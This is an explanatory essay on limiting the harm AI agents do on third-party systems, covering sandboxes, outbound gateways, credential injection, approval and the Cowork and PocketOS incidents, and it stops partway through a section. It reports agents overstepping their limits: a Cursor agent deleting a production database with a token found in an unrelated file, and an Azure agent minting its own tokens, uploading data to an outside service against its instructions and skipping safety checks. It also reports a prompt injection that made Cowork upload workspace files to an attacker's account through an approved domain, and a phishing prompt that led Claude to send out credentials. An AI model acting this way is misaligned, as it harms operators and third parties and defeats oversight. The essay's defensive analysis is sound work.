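# Containing AI agents' actions on third-party systems

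## Why a sandbox does not contain an action on someone else's system

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are programs that let it edit files, query databases, send messages or spend money. Developers usually limit the damage an agent can do by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Sandboxes are good at protecting the machine they run on, but they do little about an email, a purchase or a public post, because those take effect on someone else's machine.

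Suppose an agent has to correct a price list and tell a customer about the change. It edits a spreadsheet in its sandbox, then emails the customer the new price. An hour later, someone notices that the agent mixed up dollars and euros. They can undo the spreadsheet edit by discarding the sandbox or restoring the copy from before the edit. But the email is in the customer's mailbox, on a server that the customer's mail provider runs, so no change to the sandbox can affect it. A second email can apologise for the wrong price, but the customer has already read the first.

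Current products make the same distinction between local and remote actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies each file before editing it so that the user can rewind the change. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that these checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions on remote systems such as databases, deployments and APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another company's service). Anthropic also warns that rewinding does not restore files that a shell command changed, so even local undo is incomplete.

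Rewinding can also make matters worse, because an agent restored to a point before the email may have no record of sending it and may send it again. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of agents that save and restore their state, collects reports of such problems from 12 agent frameworks. In one of them, CrewAI, teams of agents ran twice and sent their emails again.

### Who can undo what

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. A third-party system is a service that someone else runs and on which the agent's action takes effect, such as the customer's mail server. The counterparty is the owner of such a system when that owner receives the agent's request. It could be a shop, a bank, a mail provider or an API company.

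Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect irreversible if the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions, cannot restore the earlier state alone. Examples include sending an email, posting to a public channel, making a payment on a blockchain and deleting a file from a remote store. That definition is sensible for someone building a runtime, but it leaves out what the counterparty can reverse. The company behind the remote store may keep deleted files for a month before erasing them, and a shop may take its goods back. The point of no return is the moment after which neither the agent's operator nor the counterparty can reverse the action. For a deleted file, that moment can come weeks after the agent's request.

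Reversal also has a price. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers an agent that receives a new instruction halfway through a task, so that some of its earlier actions turn out to be wrong, and sorts those actions into four classes:

- An action that changed nothing costs nothing to abandon.
- An action with an exact inverse costs whatever the inverse costs, typically little.
- An action without an exact inverse may still allow compensation, always at some cost above zero.
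- For the remaining actions no compensation exists, and the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction.

Each case of the proof follows from the definition of its class. The result implies that a better planner, prompt or model does not reduce the harm from a wrong action that has already happened. A better model may take fewer wrong actions, but the harm from each one depends on the tool, and the counterparty builds the tool for a third-party system.

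### Where a limit can still act

A sandbox does not contain an action on a third party's system, but other limits can apply before the request leaves the operator's side, when it reaches the third party, or afterwards.

The operator has the most control before a request leaves the operator's systems. An agent without a password or key for the bank cannot log in to it. An outbound gateway, a proxy that the agent's external requests must pass through, can refuse or alter a request. It often uses an allowlist, which lists the permitted destinations or actions, and refuses everything else. A gateway can also do credential injection, which means adding the real key to a request on its way out, so that the agent never holds the key and cannot leak it. The runtime can also stop and ask a person before the request goes out.

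*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The runtime holds all external effects until it has checked the combined sequence of steps, which matters when each step looks harmless by itself. *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before any destructive local action so the runtime can undo it. *Parallax* acknowledges that third-party API calls, emails and published messages may be impossible to roll back, so it asks for human approval of irreversible external actions instead.

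The counterparty can enforce limits itself. A card issuer can decline a payment above a cap. An API company can refuse a deletion because the scope of the agent's access token (the set of operations it permits) is too narrow. A shop can turn the agent away altogether. These limits hold even if an attacker has taken over both the agent and the operator's machine, but the counterparty decides which limits exist. An operator who wants a token that can create records but not delete them can't get one if the service doesn't issue it.

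Once the agent has acted, the operator can only try to undo the action, get a refund or dispute the charge, and these options depend mostly on other people's rules. Researchers have given this stage little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

### Undo it, or confine it in advance

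In *GoEx*, an early attempt to combine these limits, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from an assistant that has access to its user's email account and sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. They doubted that a container, a common form of sandbox, would solve this. Isolation gets in the way when the user wants to change a real account, and it cannot show whether the change was the one the user meant.

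At the time, people mostly checked a model's output before running it. The GoEx paper proposed running the action first and letting a human judge the result, on the grounds that the result tells a person more than the output does, though it concedes that an audit report might be an exception. Acting first is tolerable only if mistakes do little harm, so the design has two safeguards. The runtime offers an undo if the action has one. Otherwise it falls back on "damage confinement", a limit that the user accepts beforehand based on how much risk they will tolerate. In the paper's example, a user can live with a pizza going to the wrong address but would rather keep the agent away from the bank.

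GoEx undoes actions using a table that pairs each action with its reverse call. When the agent uses an API, GoEx looks up the reverse call, and if the table has none, it has the language model write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, for next time. The stated philosophy is to let the model be wrong at most once. That is fine for a file, but a single wrong action on a live customer account may be enough to cause harm. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it. Databases are easier, because GoEx can hold a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back.

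Patil and colleagues built a crude version of damage confinement. GoEx searched the user's prompt for the name of a service. If the prompt mentioned Slack, the agent got the Slack credentials and not the bank's. This usefully keeps an agent with a Slack task out of the bank account, but it does not prevent the error in the paper's own example, an email sent to the wrong person. The user did ask for an email, so the agent gets the mail credentials and can send the message to anyone. The paper's alternative is to let the agent read mail but not send it, which would prevent the error but also leave the agent unable to send the email the user asked for.

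The paper also counts deleting a Slack message as an undo, although colleagues may have read it by then. Two years later, *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, written at Amazon, that treats such cases separately. It grades every tool as read-only, reversible, "agent-reversible" or irreversible, according to how far the runtime can undo its effects. "Agent-reversible" means that the runtime can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect. A tool that combines several kinds of effect gets the least reversible of their grades.

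A separate question is whether a capability token bounds the tool's reach. This token is internal to L3M and is different from the access token that a web service issues. It is a value that the agent's code cannot forge, and it lists the directories, code repositories or web hosts that the tool may touch. A human sets the outer limits, and the runtime offers the agent no tool for which it lacks the tokens. If tokens bound everything a tool does, L3M classes the tool as "tame" even when nobody can undo the result, because the human approved its reach in advance. A few of the entries show how this comes out:

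| What the tool may do | Can L3M undo it? | Does a token bound it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the agent's directories | nothing to undo | yes | jail |
| Change files in the agent's directories | yes | yes | tame |
| Commit code on the agent's own branches | the agent's own state only | yes | tame |
| Push code to the remote repositories its token names | no | yes | tame |
| Fetch pages from the web hosts its token names | no | yes | tame |
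| Run a shell command in a sandbox without network | no | no | wild |
| Run database commands on a remote cluster | no | no | wild |

By default, the agent takes jail and tame actions without asking, while every wild call goes to review. "Tame" covers both actions that can be undone and actions that are bounded in advance. A push to a remote repository is classed as tame, like an edit to a local file, but no one can undo the push. Eisenach and colleagues say that the tier determines where reviewers spend their attention and does not certify that an operation is harmless. They give the example of an agent that can read a secret key and copy it into a file it has permission to push. After the push, L3M has no control over the key.

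The token limits where a request may go but not what it contains. L3M's list of principal effects also includes no payments or ordinary email, so any account of how it treats purchases and correspondence is still an extrapolation.

Confinement also reduces how much useful work an agent completes. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, with three attempts at each, L3M scored 41.7% when the agent had an unreviewed shell and 27.0% when it had only tame tools. Claude Code with its permission checks off scored 59.5%, a gap the L3M team attributes to not having tuned its system. All of these tasks run inside containers, so the scores measure what an agent loses by giving up the shell, but not how well the tiers would limit harm to an outside party.

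### A worst-case bound

Neither design puts a figure on the damage. Where the damage is money, simple arithmetic supplies one:

**Unrecovered loss ≤ (1 − q) × min(B, c × r × T)**

Here c is the cap on the loss from one action, r is the number of actions the agent can take per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone stops it. B is the total budget, and q is the share of the loss that the operator is sure to recover.

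Suppose an agent can make ten payments an hour of up to $50 each, and nobody notices for three hours that it is buying the wrong things. It could spend up to 50 × 10 × 3 = $1,500. With a total budget of $400, it could spend only that much, and if the operator is sure of getting half back, the loss is at most $200.

In this example the agent can exhaust the budget in 48 minutes. If it does, stopping it after three hours instead of thirty saves no money, and faster monitoring helps only if someone reacts within the 48 minutes. Without the budget, every further hour costs up to another $500, or $250 after refunds.

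The bound is only as good as the numbers in it, and each is easy to get wrong:

- The cap c has to cover the largest loss that one action can cause, which may have nothing to do with its price. A call that costs a cent and deletes a customer database does not have a c of one cent.
- A rate limit that resets on the hour allows forty payments in a three-hour stretch that touches four clock hours, where r × T gives thirty.
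- A budget only counts if something outside the agent enforces it. An instruction in the prompt to spend no more than $400 is a request. If the operator runs five agents with a card each, the budgets add up.
- If half the shops the agent can use give refunds, q is zero, because in the worst case the agent spends everything at the other half.

Some actions have no meaningful c. If an agent publishes the key to a company's cloud account, the loss depends on who finds the key and what they do before someone revokes it, and revoking it does not retrieve the data they copied. A defamatory post injures a person who never dealt with the operator and agreed to no cap, and deleting the post does not remove the copies readers have made. A rate limit does not help when one action is enough to cause the harm. The operator needs to prevent these actions altogether, by keeping the secret or the posting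 account out of the agent's reach, or by having a person review each request first.

### Approval as the only limit

Asking a person for permission is the oldest of these controls and the easiest to add. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running commands or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

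Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them, and a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an even higher rate, 97%, but also describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better before anyone could rely on approval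 alone.

Part of the problem is what the permission prompt shows the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and filesystems, finds that user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a routine-looking command can start a script that does anything. Users do object when they understand what they are being asked to approve. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

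An attacker can also fool the person who approves the agent's actions. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had started the task willingly, so there was nothing suspicious to ask them about. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the upload and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

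Human approval makes bad actions rarer, but it leaves each one as large as before because it does not lower c or B in the bound above. The same is true of replacing the human with a classifier. In an earlier test at Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

Approval makes more sense when the system reserves it for the few actions that are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This figure is rough because Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and some of the actions may have been simulations. If it is close to right, a system that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt about once every 125 calls.

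L3M partly does this. A second model reviews each wild call and can suggest a tame alternative, and the agent can then defend its choice. A human decides only if the two still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of reviewed calls in the Terminal-Bench runs. The review added a median of 8.6 seconds per call and about 50% more tokens per attempt. It can still miss things because, as Eisenach and colleagues note, the agent writes its own justification and can leave out what private data an otherwise permitted request carries.

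## An outbound gateway and the Claude Cowork file upload

The operator sets up the sandbox so that the agent's requests can leave only through an outbound gateway. The gateway applies the same rules to each request, whatever the agent's reason for sending it, and unlike a person reviewing prompts, it is not subject to fatigue. How much those rules can prevent depends on how much of each request the gateway can read.

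### One request, from agent to destination

Suppose a shop's support agent has to refund a customer $40. It writes a short script that calls the payment company's API at api.example.com. The script's encrypted connection goes to the gateway, which drops it unless that host is on its allowlist. If the host is listed, the gateway passes the request on. The payment company then checks the key in the request, pays out $40 and returns a confirmation through the gateway.

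The encryption here is TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. When a TLS connection opens, the client normally sends the hostname unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication. The path, the key and the amount are all encrypted, so a gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can read only the hostname. It can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $40,000 one, or a refund from the deletion of a customer record. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the manual for the hosting company's sandbox product, describes passing traffic through without decrypting it as the normal treatment of an allowed domain. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the same design in Claude Code's built-in proxy, and Docker has documented a domain filter that also does not inspect content.

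The firewall sees only the hostname that the client claims. In domain fronting, the client puts an approved hostname in the unencrypted field and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same infrastructure serves both sites and the provider allows the mismatch, the request reaches the unapproved site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall does not block them by default. A Vercel policy that allows IP address ranges but lists no domains also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, so code can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

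To read the rest of the request, the gateway has to terminate TLS, which means decrypting the connection itself. It presents its own certificate for api.example.com, which the sandbox accepts because the operator has configured it to trust the gateway's certificate authority. The gateway then applies its rules to the decrypted request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination.

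Vercel's rules can then match on the path, the query string, the headers and the method, a verb such as GET or POST that indicates the kind of operation the client wants. One rule could accept POST requests to the refund path, and a final rule could reject everything else at that host. The final rule is necessary because Vercel still sends requests that match no rule to the allowed domain, so an operator who writes only the first rule has restricted nothing.

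Vercel lists no matcher for the body of a request, where a payment API would usually expect the amount. To check the amount, an operator can have Vercel forward the request to their own proxy. Some gateways instead work with tool calls, in which the agent names a tool and fills in its parameters. Google describes an Agent Gateway that decodes calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and checks them against the administrator's policy.

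None of these fields show whether the shop owed the customer a refund, or whether an attached file contains a trade secret. To judge what a request means, gateways use a classifier. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains how to hand content decisions to Model Armor, a separate Google service. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows that Amazon's equivalent produces a score from 0 to 1, which the gateway compares with a threshold. Some harmful requests will again be missed because they score below the threshold, and a stricter threshold will block more harmless ones.

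### How credential injection works

The refund script also needs a key that the payment company accepts. If the operator puts the key in the sandbox, every program there can potentially read it, including one that an attacker has tricked the agent into running. A gateway that terminates TLS can keep the key outside:

1. The operator stores the real key at the gateway and links it to a destination.
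2. The operator gives the sandbox a stand-in token, which is useless anywhere else, or no credential at all.
3. The script sends its request in the usual way, with the stand-in where the key would go.
4. The gateway decrypts the request and checks it against the rule for that key.
5. If the request passes, the gateway inserts the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
6. The payment company receives an ordinary request with a valid key and replies through the gateway.

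Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the version with stand-in tokens, in which a file on the host maps each token to a real key. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), the sandbox sends a request without the credential, and a program outside the sandbox adds it. Either way, the operator relies on the gateway remaining secure. Nous Research warns that iron-proxy's guarantee fails if an attacker steals the certificate authority's private key or redirects the traffic to another proxy.

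Microsoft adopted injection after an incident with Azure SRE Agent, its agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems. During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use. No attacker was involved, but the agent had replaced the credential Microsoft chose for it with one it obtained itself.

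Microsoft responded by moving the agent's code into a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Programs there receive an opaque handle instead of a token. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A handle for pushing code to one GitHub repository doesn't work for another, even though both are at github.com. Tools such as git need no changes because they still request a credential in the normal way.

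Injection prevents the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still use it for anything the gateway's rules and the key's scope allow. Secrets can also enter the sandbox as data, for instance when an Azure command returns a database connection string. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes such secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

A further gap is that the agent may get a key from somebody else.

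### The upload to an approved domain

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can read a workspace folder that the user selects, but the user's credentials stay outside it, in the computer's keychain. An outbound proxy passes traffic only to approved hosts. These included api.anthropic.com, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function.

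In May 2026, Anthropic described an attack on this setup that a third party had disclosed to it. The attacker prepares a file containing hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and the file ends up in the user's workspace. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions, opening other files in the workspace and using the attacker's key to send them to Anthropic's Files API, a file storage service. The proxy allows the request because api.anthropic.com is on its list, and the files arrive in the attacker's account.

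Anthropic did not name the third party, but the attack matches one that the security firm PromptArmor made public in January. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to PromptArmor's report on 14 January. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already used the same Files API to get data out of Claude's code interpreter, as SecurityWeek reported in *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

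The proxy correctly identified the destination as api.anthropic.com, a host the operator had approved. But every Anthropic API customer uses that hostname, and the key in the request determines whose account receives the file. A filter that checks only the hostname therefore can't distinguish an upload to the user's account from one to the attacker's.

Anthropic says it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but that "capability grant" may be a better description. Approving a domain approves every function the agent can reach through it. When Anthropic allowed Cowork to call Claude, it also allowed Cowork to upload files to any Anthropic account.

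Many other hosts pose the same problem. Anthropic's current Claude Desktop documentation warns administrators that if an approved host is shared by many organisations, such as a cloud provider's API endpoint, an agent's shell can use any account's credentials there. A company that approves its cloud provider so that the agent can save reports therefore also lets the agent reach any other customer's account for which it has credentials. A longer list makes this worse because someone has to check what each host lets outsiders do.

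In the Cowork attack, Claude could still upload only the files that the virtual machine could read, so the rest of the user's computer was out of reach. But it could upload any file in the workspace folder, and a single file there could be worth more than everything else on the computer. Anthropic runs the service that received the files, so it could presumably delete them from the attacker's account, but it would have to do so before the attacker chose to download them.

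### Why the repair sits inside the virtual machine

Anthropic could not take api.anthropic.com off the list, so it had to separate Cowork's legitimate calls from the attacker's. Each Cowork virtual machine receives its own session token, which has narrower powers than the user's account and which Anthropic can revoke separately. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects any request made with the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, because those fetches would bypass the check.

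Rejecting the upload at Anthropic's servers is difficult because the attacker's key is a valid key for a real account, and people upload files to their own accounts all the time. Anthropic says that, to the server, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other API client. The server can verify the key and identify its account, but it can't determine that the key came from a malicious document on somebody else's computer.

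The virtual machine has been issued exactly one token. Any other key must have come from somewhere else, so the proxy can reject it without working out whether it is malicious.

This argument shows why the check has to happen on the user's side, but not why it has to happen inside the virtual machine. The host computer could in principle also keep a record of the session token, and a proxy there would be harder for the agent's code to tamper with. Anthropic doesn't discuss that option. It says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system and would keep working even if an agent gained full administrative control within that system. A proxy inside the virtual machine doesn't get that protection from its location. Microsoft concluded from its own incidents that enforcement belongs outside the environment that the agent can inspect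 or influence.

Vercel documents a firewall feature that could produce a similar result from outside the sandbox by overwriting a chosen header on every request to a domain. If an operator used it to replace the attacker's API key with their own, the stolen files would go to the operator's account. The rule would have to cover every header in which the API accepts a key and match every request to the domain, because the firewall leaves unmatched requests unchanged.

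Either repair fixes the problem for only one host. If the allowlist also includes a shared storage service, the attacker can put a key for that service in the malicious file, and the operator needs another check to catch it. Anthropic draws a broader lesson about custom software, because the virtual machine and other standard isolation tools worked as intended, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed.

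### Evidence from a phishing test and a screenshot

Claude would have uploaded nothing in the Cowork attack if it had ignored the instructions in the file. Anthropic reports strong but not complete resistance on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The figure rose to between 5% and 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

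In an internal phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably one successful prompt worked and are little evidence of how often phishing works in general. They also expose a weakness in defences that judge an action by what the user wants, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

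A gateway that refuses uploads to unlisted hosts would have treated all 25 runs alike. Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with such a gateway, so this conclusion is inferred from how a gateway works. It also depends on the settings. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including the file where cloud credentials are usually stored. Commands also inherit any credentials in the environment variables of the program that started them. No network domain is approved in advance, but the first request to a new one prompts the user for approval, and an employee who has just been persuaded to run the script may well approve it. Administrators can make requests to unlisted domains fail without a prompt.

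The attacker would also adapt to an allowlist. The prompt in the exercise told Claude to send the credentials to an external address that an allowlist would probably have blocked. If the prompt had named an account at an approved shared host instead, the request would have passed a hostname check, as the Cowork upload did. The prompt also told Claude to encode the credentials first, which could get them past a scanner that looks for the text of a key. Keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach avoids both problems.

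Microsoft gives an example that involved no attacker. Its Azure agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for viewing images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the returned text. It did this despite instructions in its prompt not to send data out this way. The image was a test, so no customer data leaked, but a customer's screenshot could have gone to the same unvetted company and stayed in its logs.

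A list of approved hosts is enough in this case. Microsoft now blocks all outbound traffic by default at a boundary the agent can't change, so the agent can still try to call the text-recognition service, but the request doesn't get out. Nobody had to predict that an agent would call such a service. Once a host is approved, though, the operator must work out in advance which of that host's functions could do harm.

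The operator can also change the list during a task. Vercel suggests giving the sandbox internet access while it downloads software and data, then cutting off that access before untrusted code starts. This works well for analysing a private spreadsheet but is no use when the task is to send something out.

### Tools that go around the gateway

So far the agent has sent its requests from inside the sandbox. But agents do much of their outside work through tools that run elsewhere, and these often have their own network connections. The documentation from Anthropic for Claude Code, from Anthropic for Cowork on its Team and Enterprise plans, and from GitHub for its Copilot coding agent sets out how far each product's network limit extends:

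| Product | What the limit covers | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | MCP tools, web fetches and control of the user's screen |
| Cowork's network permissions | Code that Cowork runs | MCP connectors, web search, web fetches and the Chrome extension |
| Copilot's agent firewall | Programs the agent starts from its shell | MCP servers and setup steps |

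Some of these routes have their own limits. For example, Claude Code applies permission rules to its web fetches and MCP tools. But if an administrator approves three domains for the sandbox and then connects a mail account, the agent also has a route to any email address, and the domain list won't show it.

A hosted connector's traffic to a third-party service bypasses the operator's gateway entirely. For example, when an agent asks a connector on the vendor's servers to send an email, the connector, which holds the mail account's credentials, contacts the mail provider from the vendor's network.

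Arcjet's *A sandbox is not a tool policy* describes the same arrangement in Eve, a framework for building agents. Model-written code runs in a sandbox, while the tools and connections run in the main application with all its secrets and unrestricted network access. Cutting off the sandbox's network therefore doesn't stop the email tool from sending mail. Arcjet sells a product for checking tool calls, so it has a reason to stress this gap, but the tables of exceptions in other companies' manuals support its point.

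Vendors differ in what they put in place of the gateway. GitHub warns that once an administrator has configured an MCP server, Copilot uses its tools without asking for approval. By default, Anthropic requires members of Team and Enterprise organisations to approve a connector's write tools in each Cowork task. It exempts read-only tools only if the connector labels them read-only, which most custom connectors don't do, so members also have to approve harmless lookups. This is likely to cause approval fatigue.

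A gateway such as Google's can bring some of this traffic back under control if the operator configures the agent to send its MCP calls through it. The gateway can then refuse a call to a tool, but it can't control what the tool's server does with a call it lets through. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also reports the file's size to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. A user could find this by reading the code, but the code of a tool on someone else's server may not be available.

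Anthropic points out that the company behind a remote tool can also change it at any time after the operator approves it, whereas the operator can pin the version of a locally installed tool. Microsoft found and closed a gap in its own system that let an MCP server quietly expand what it offered after Microsoft had accepted the server.

### Rules on recipient, amount and method

One could reply that the rules were too coarse. An operator who approves whole domains will see agents take actions the operator didn't expect, but a gateway that inspects each call could approve a particular recipient, a maximum amount or a single method. Current products offer such rules, and some of them work.

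The Cowork repair is in effect a rule about the recipient, since the token determines which account receives an upload. It works because there is only one correct recipient, and the proxy can identify it before the request arrives. Microsoft's single-use handles work for the same reason. When the agent asks to push to a given repository, the proxy can check that the push goes there. Recipient rules are harder to write when the agent has to deal with new people, as it does with email.

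Limits on amounts look easier to enforce. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes rules for the gateway that Amazon's cloud business offers to agent developers. These rules can depend on the caller, the action, the gateway and the input values. In one example, a rule allows a refund agent to process refunds of less than $500. The gateway would refuse a $40,000 refund, and the agent could not override the refusal.

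But the rule would allow a $499 refund to the wrong customer, and then another. According to AWS, a rule can use only the input of the call itself, apart from some extra access for content screening, so it appears unable to add up earlier refunds. In the worst-case bound, the rule sets c, the cap on one action, but leaves the total budget B unlimited. An agent that makes ten refunds an hour for three hours could pay out almost $15,000 without breaking the rule. The total would have to come from a system that keeps track of refunds, such as the payment company's.

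The example rule also compares a number with 500 without checking the currency. If the refund tool accepts several currencies, the operator needs to add a currency condition, because 499 is worth a different amount in each. Otherwise, the rule would not stop an agent that confuses dollars with euros.

Rules on the HTTP method help to separate reading from writing, but a request that only reads can still send data out. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Desktop, the web fetch tool in Cowork and Chat lets the model supply only an address, with no added headers, credentials or request body, which rules out an ordinary file upload. But an agent could still put a customer's name in the address, and the site would receive it. The tool therefore still needs its allowlist, which the app checks again whenever a site redirects the request.

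Other harmful requests have the right recipient, the right method and nothing odd in any field. In an example that Adam and colleagues observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a user asks an agent to start a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which the agent publishes with everything else. Copying the file and publishing a project were each fine on their own. A rule that blocked every push to GitHub would prevent the leak but also the task, and Adam and colleagues expect users to switch such rules off quickly.

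A content filter might catch that key if it recognises the format, but it would have had nothing to catch in another of Microsoft's incidents. The Azure agent had instructions to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled an earlier case in which the shutdown had been safe and went ahead anyway. It had permission to shut down the machine, and the command looked the same as it would have after five successful checks.

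Microsoft proposes judging each operation together with its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a disposable test machine is less risky than shutting down one that customers depend on, and neither should go ahead if the check used to justify it never ran. A separate guard, outside the agent's own reasoning, would score each action on all three and hold the risky ones for review. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. In production, it currently uses a much simpler rule: the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked.

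Even a correct rule covers only the route it is placed on. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool could still be run through a different execution channel, and has since closed that gap. For tools on remote servers, Adam and colleagues propose that the tool's developer wrap each risky operation in a small sandbox, with limits supplied from the user's side on every call. An automatic analysis of the code would confirm that the risky operations were wrapped, and the server would have to prove that it was running the same code. They have tried parts of this on one real tool server. The approach could close much of the gap for remote tools, but only if whoever runs the tool cooperates.

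The gateway's rules cannot control a request after it has gone through. The gateway can keep a log to help the operator find out what happened, though Anthropic notes that after a successful injection the log may show only an authorised API call. The delivered content can also have further effects. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Anthropic could monitor its own Slack, but when a message or command has gone to another company's system, only that company can say what effects it had there and whether any of them can be undone.

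## A hosting provider's API and the deleted PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. This was the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. PocketOS kept it at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications and data, so the deletion happened on Railway's machines. Railway's rules determined whether the request went through and how long the data was kept afterward.

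### One API call

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by a Railway employee, Abdelwahab, agree on the main events. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent Railway's API a volumeDelete request with the ID of a volume. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

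Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the request would affect only staging and had not checked, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The rule as quoted didn't strictly apply, because volumeDelete is not a command in git, a tool for managing versions of code. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the model could still have failed to follow it.

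*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses that involve AI, identifies two places where production had no technical protection. The agent could read a token with broad powers, and Railway stored the volume's backups where the call that deleted the volume would also delete them. An outbound gateway could have blocked the call, but Railway serves its whole API from one web address, so the gateway would have had to read the body of each request or block all requests to that address.

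### Where the two accounts differ

Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so the date was 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date, and Abdelwahab gives none. Second-hand reports have caused confusion about the date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, the day Crane wrote his post.

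The more important disagreement is about the token. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. Crane says Railway's token-creation screen did not warn him that the token could also delete volumes. He adds that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the screen didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

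Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab's claim that narrower tokens existed. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described a project token that works in only one environment, such as staging. It also warned that a token tied to a personal account can access all of that user's resources. Customers could have learned this from the reference, but might not have if they relied only on the screen where tokens are created.

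The two sides also differ on how surprising the deletion was. Abdelwahab says the agent used a legacy endpoint, and Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as saying such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the call among its ordinary examples, with a note that it permanently deletes the volume and all its data.

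### What the four token types reach

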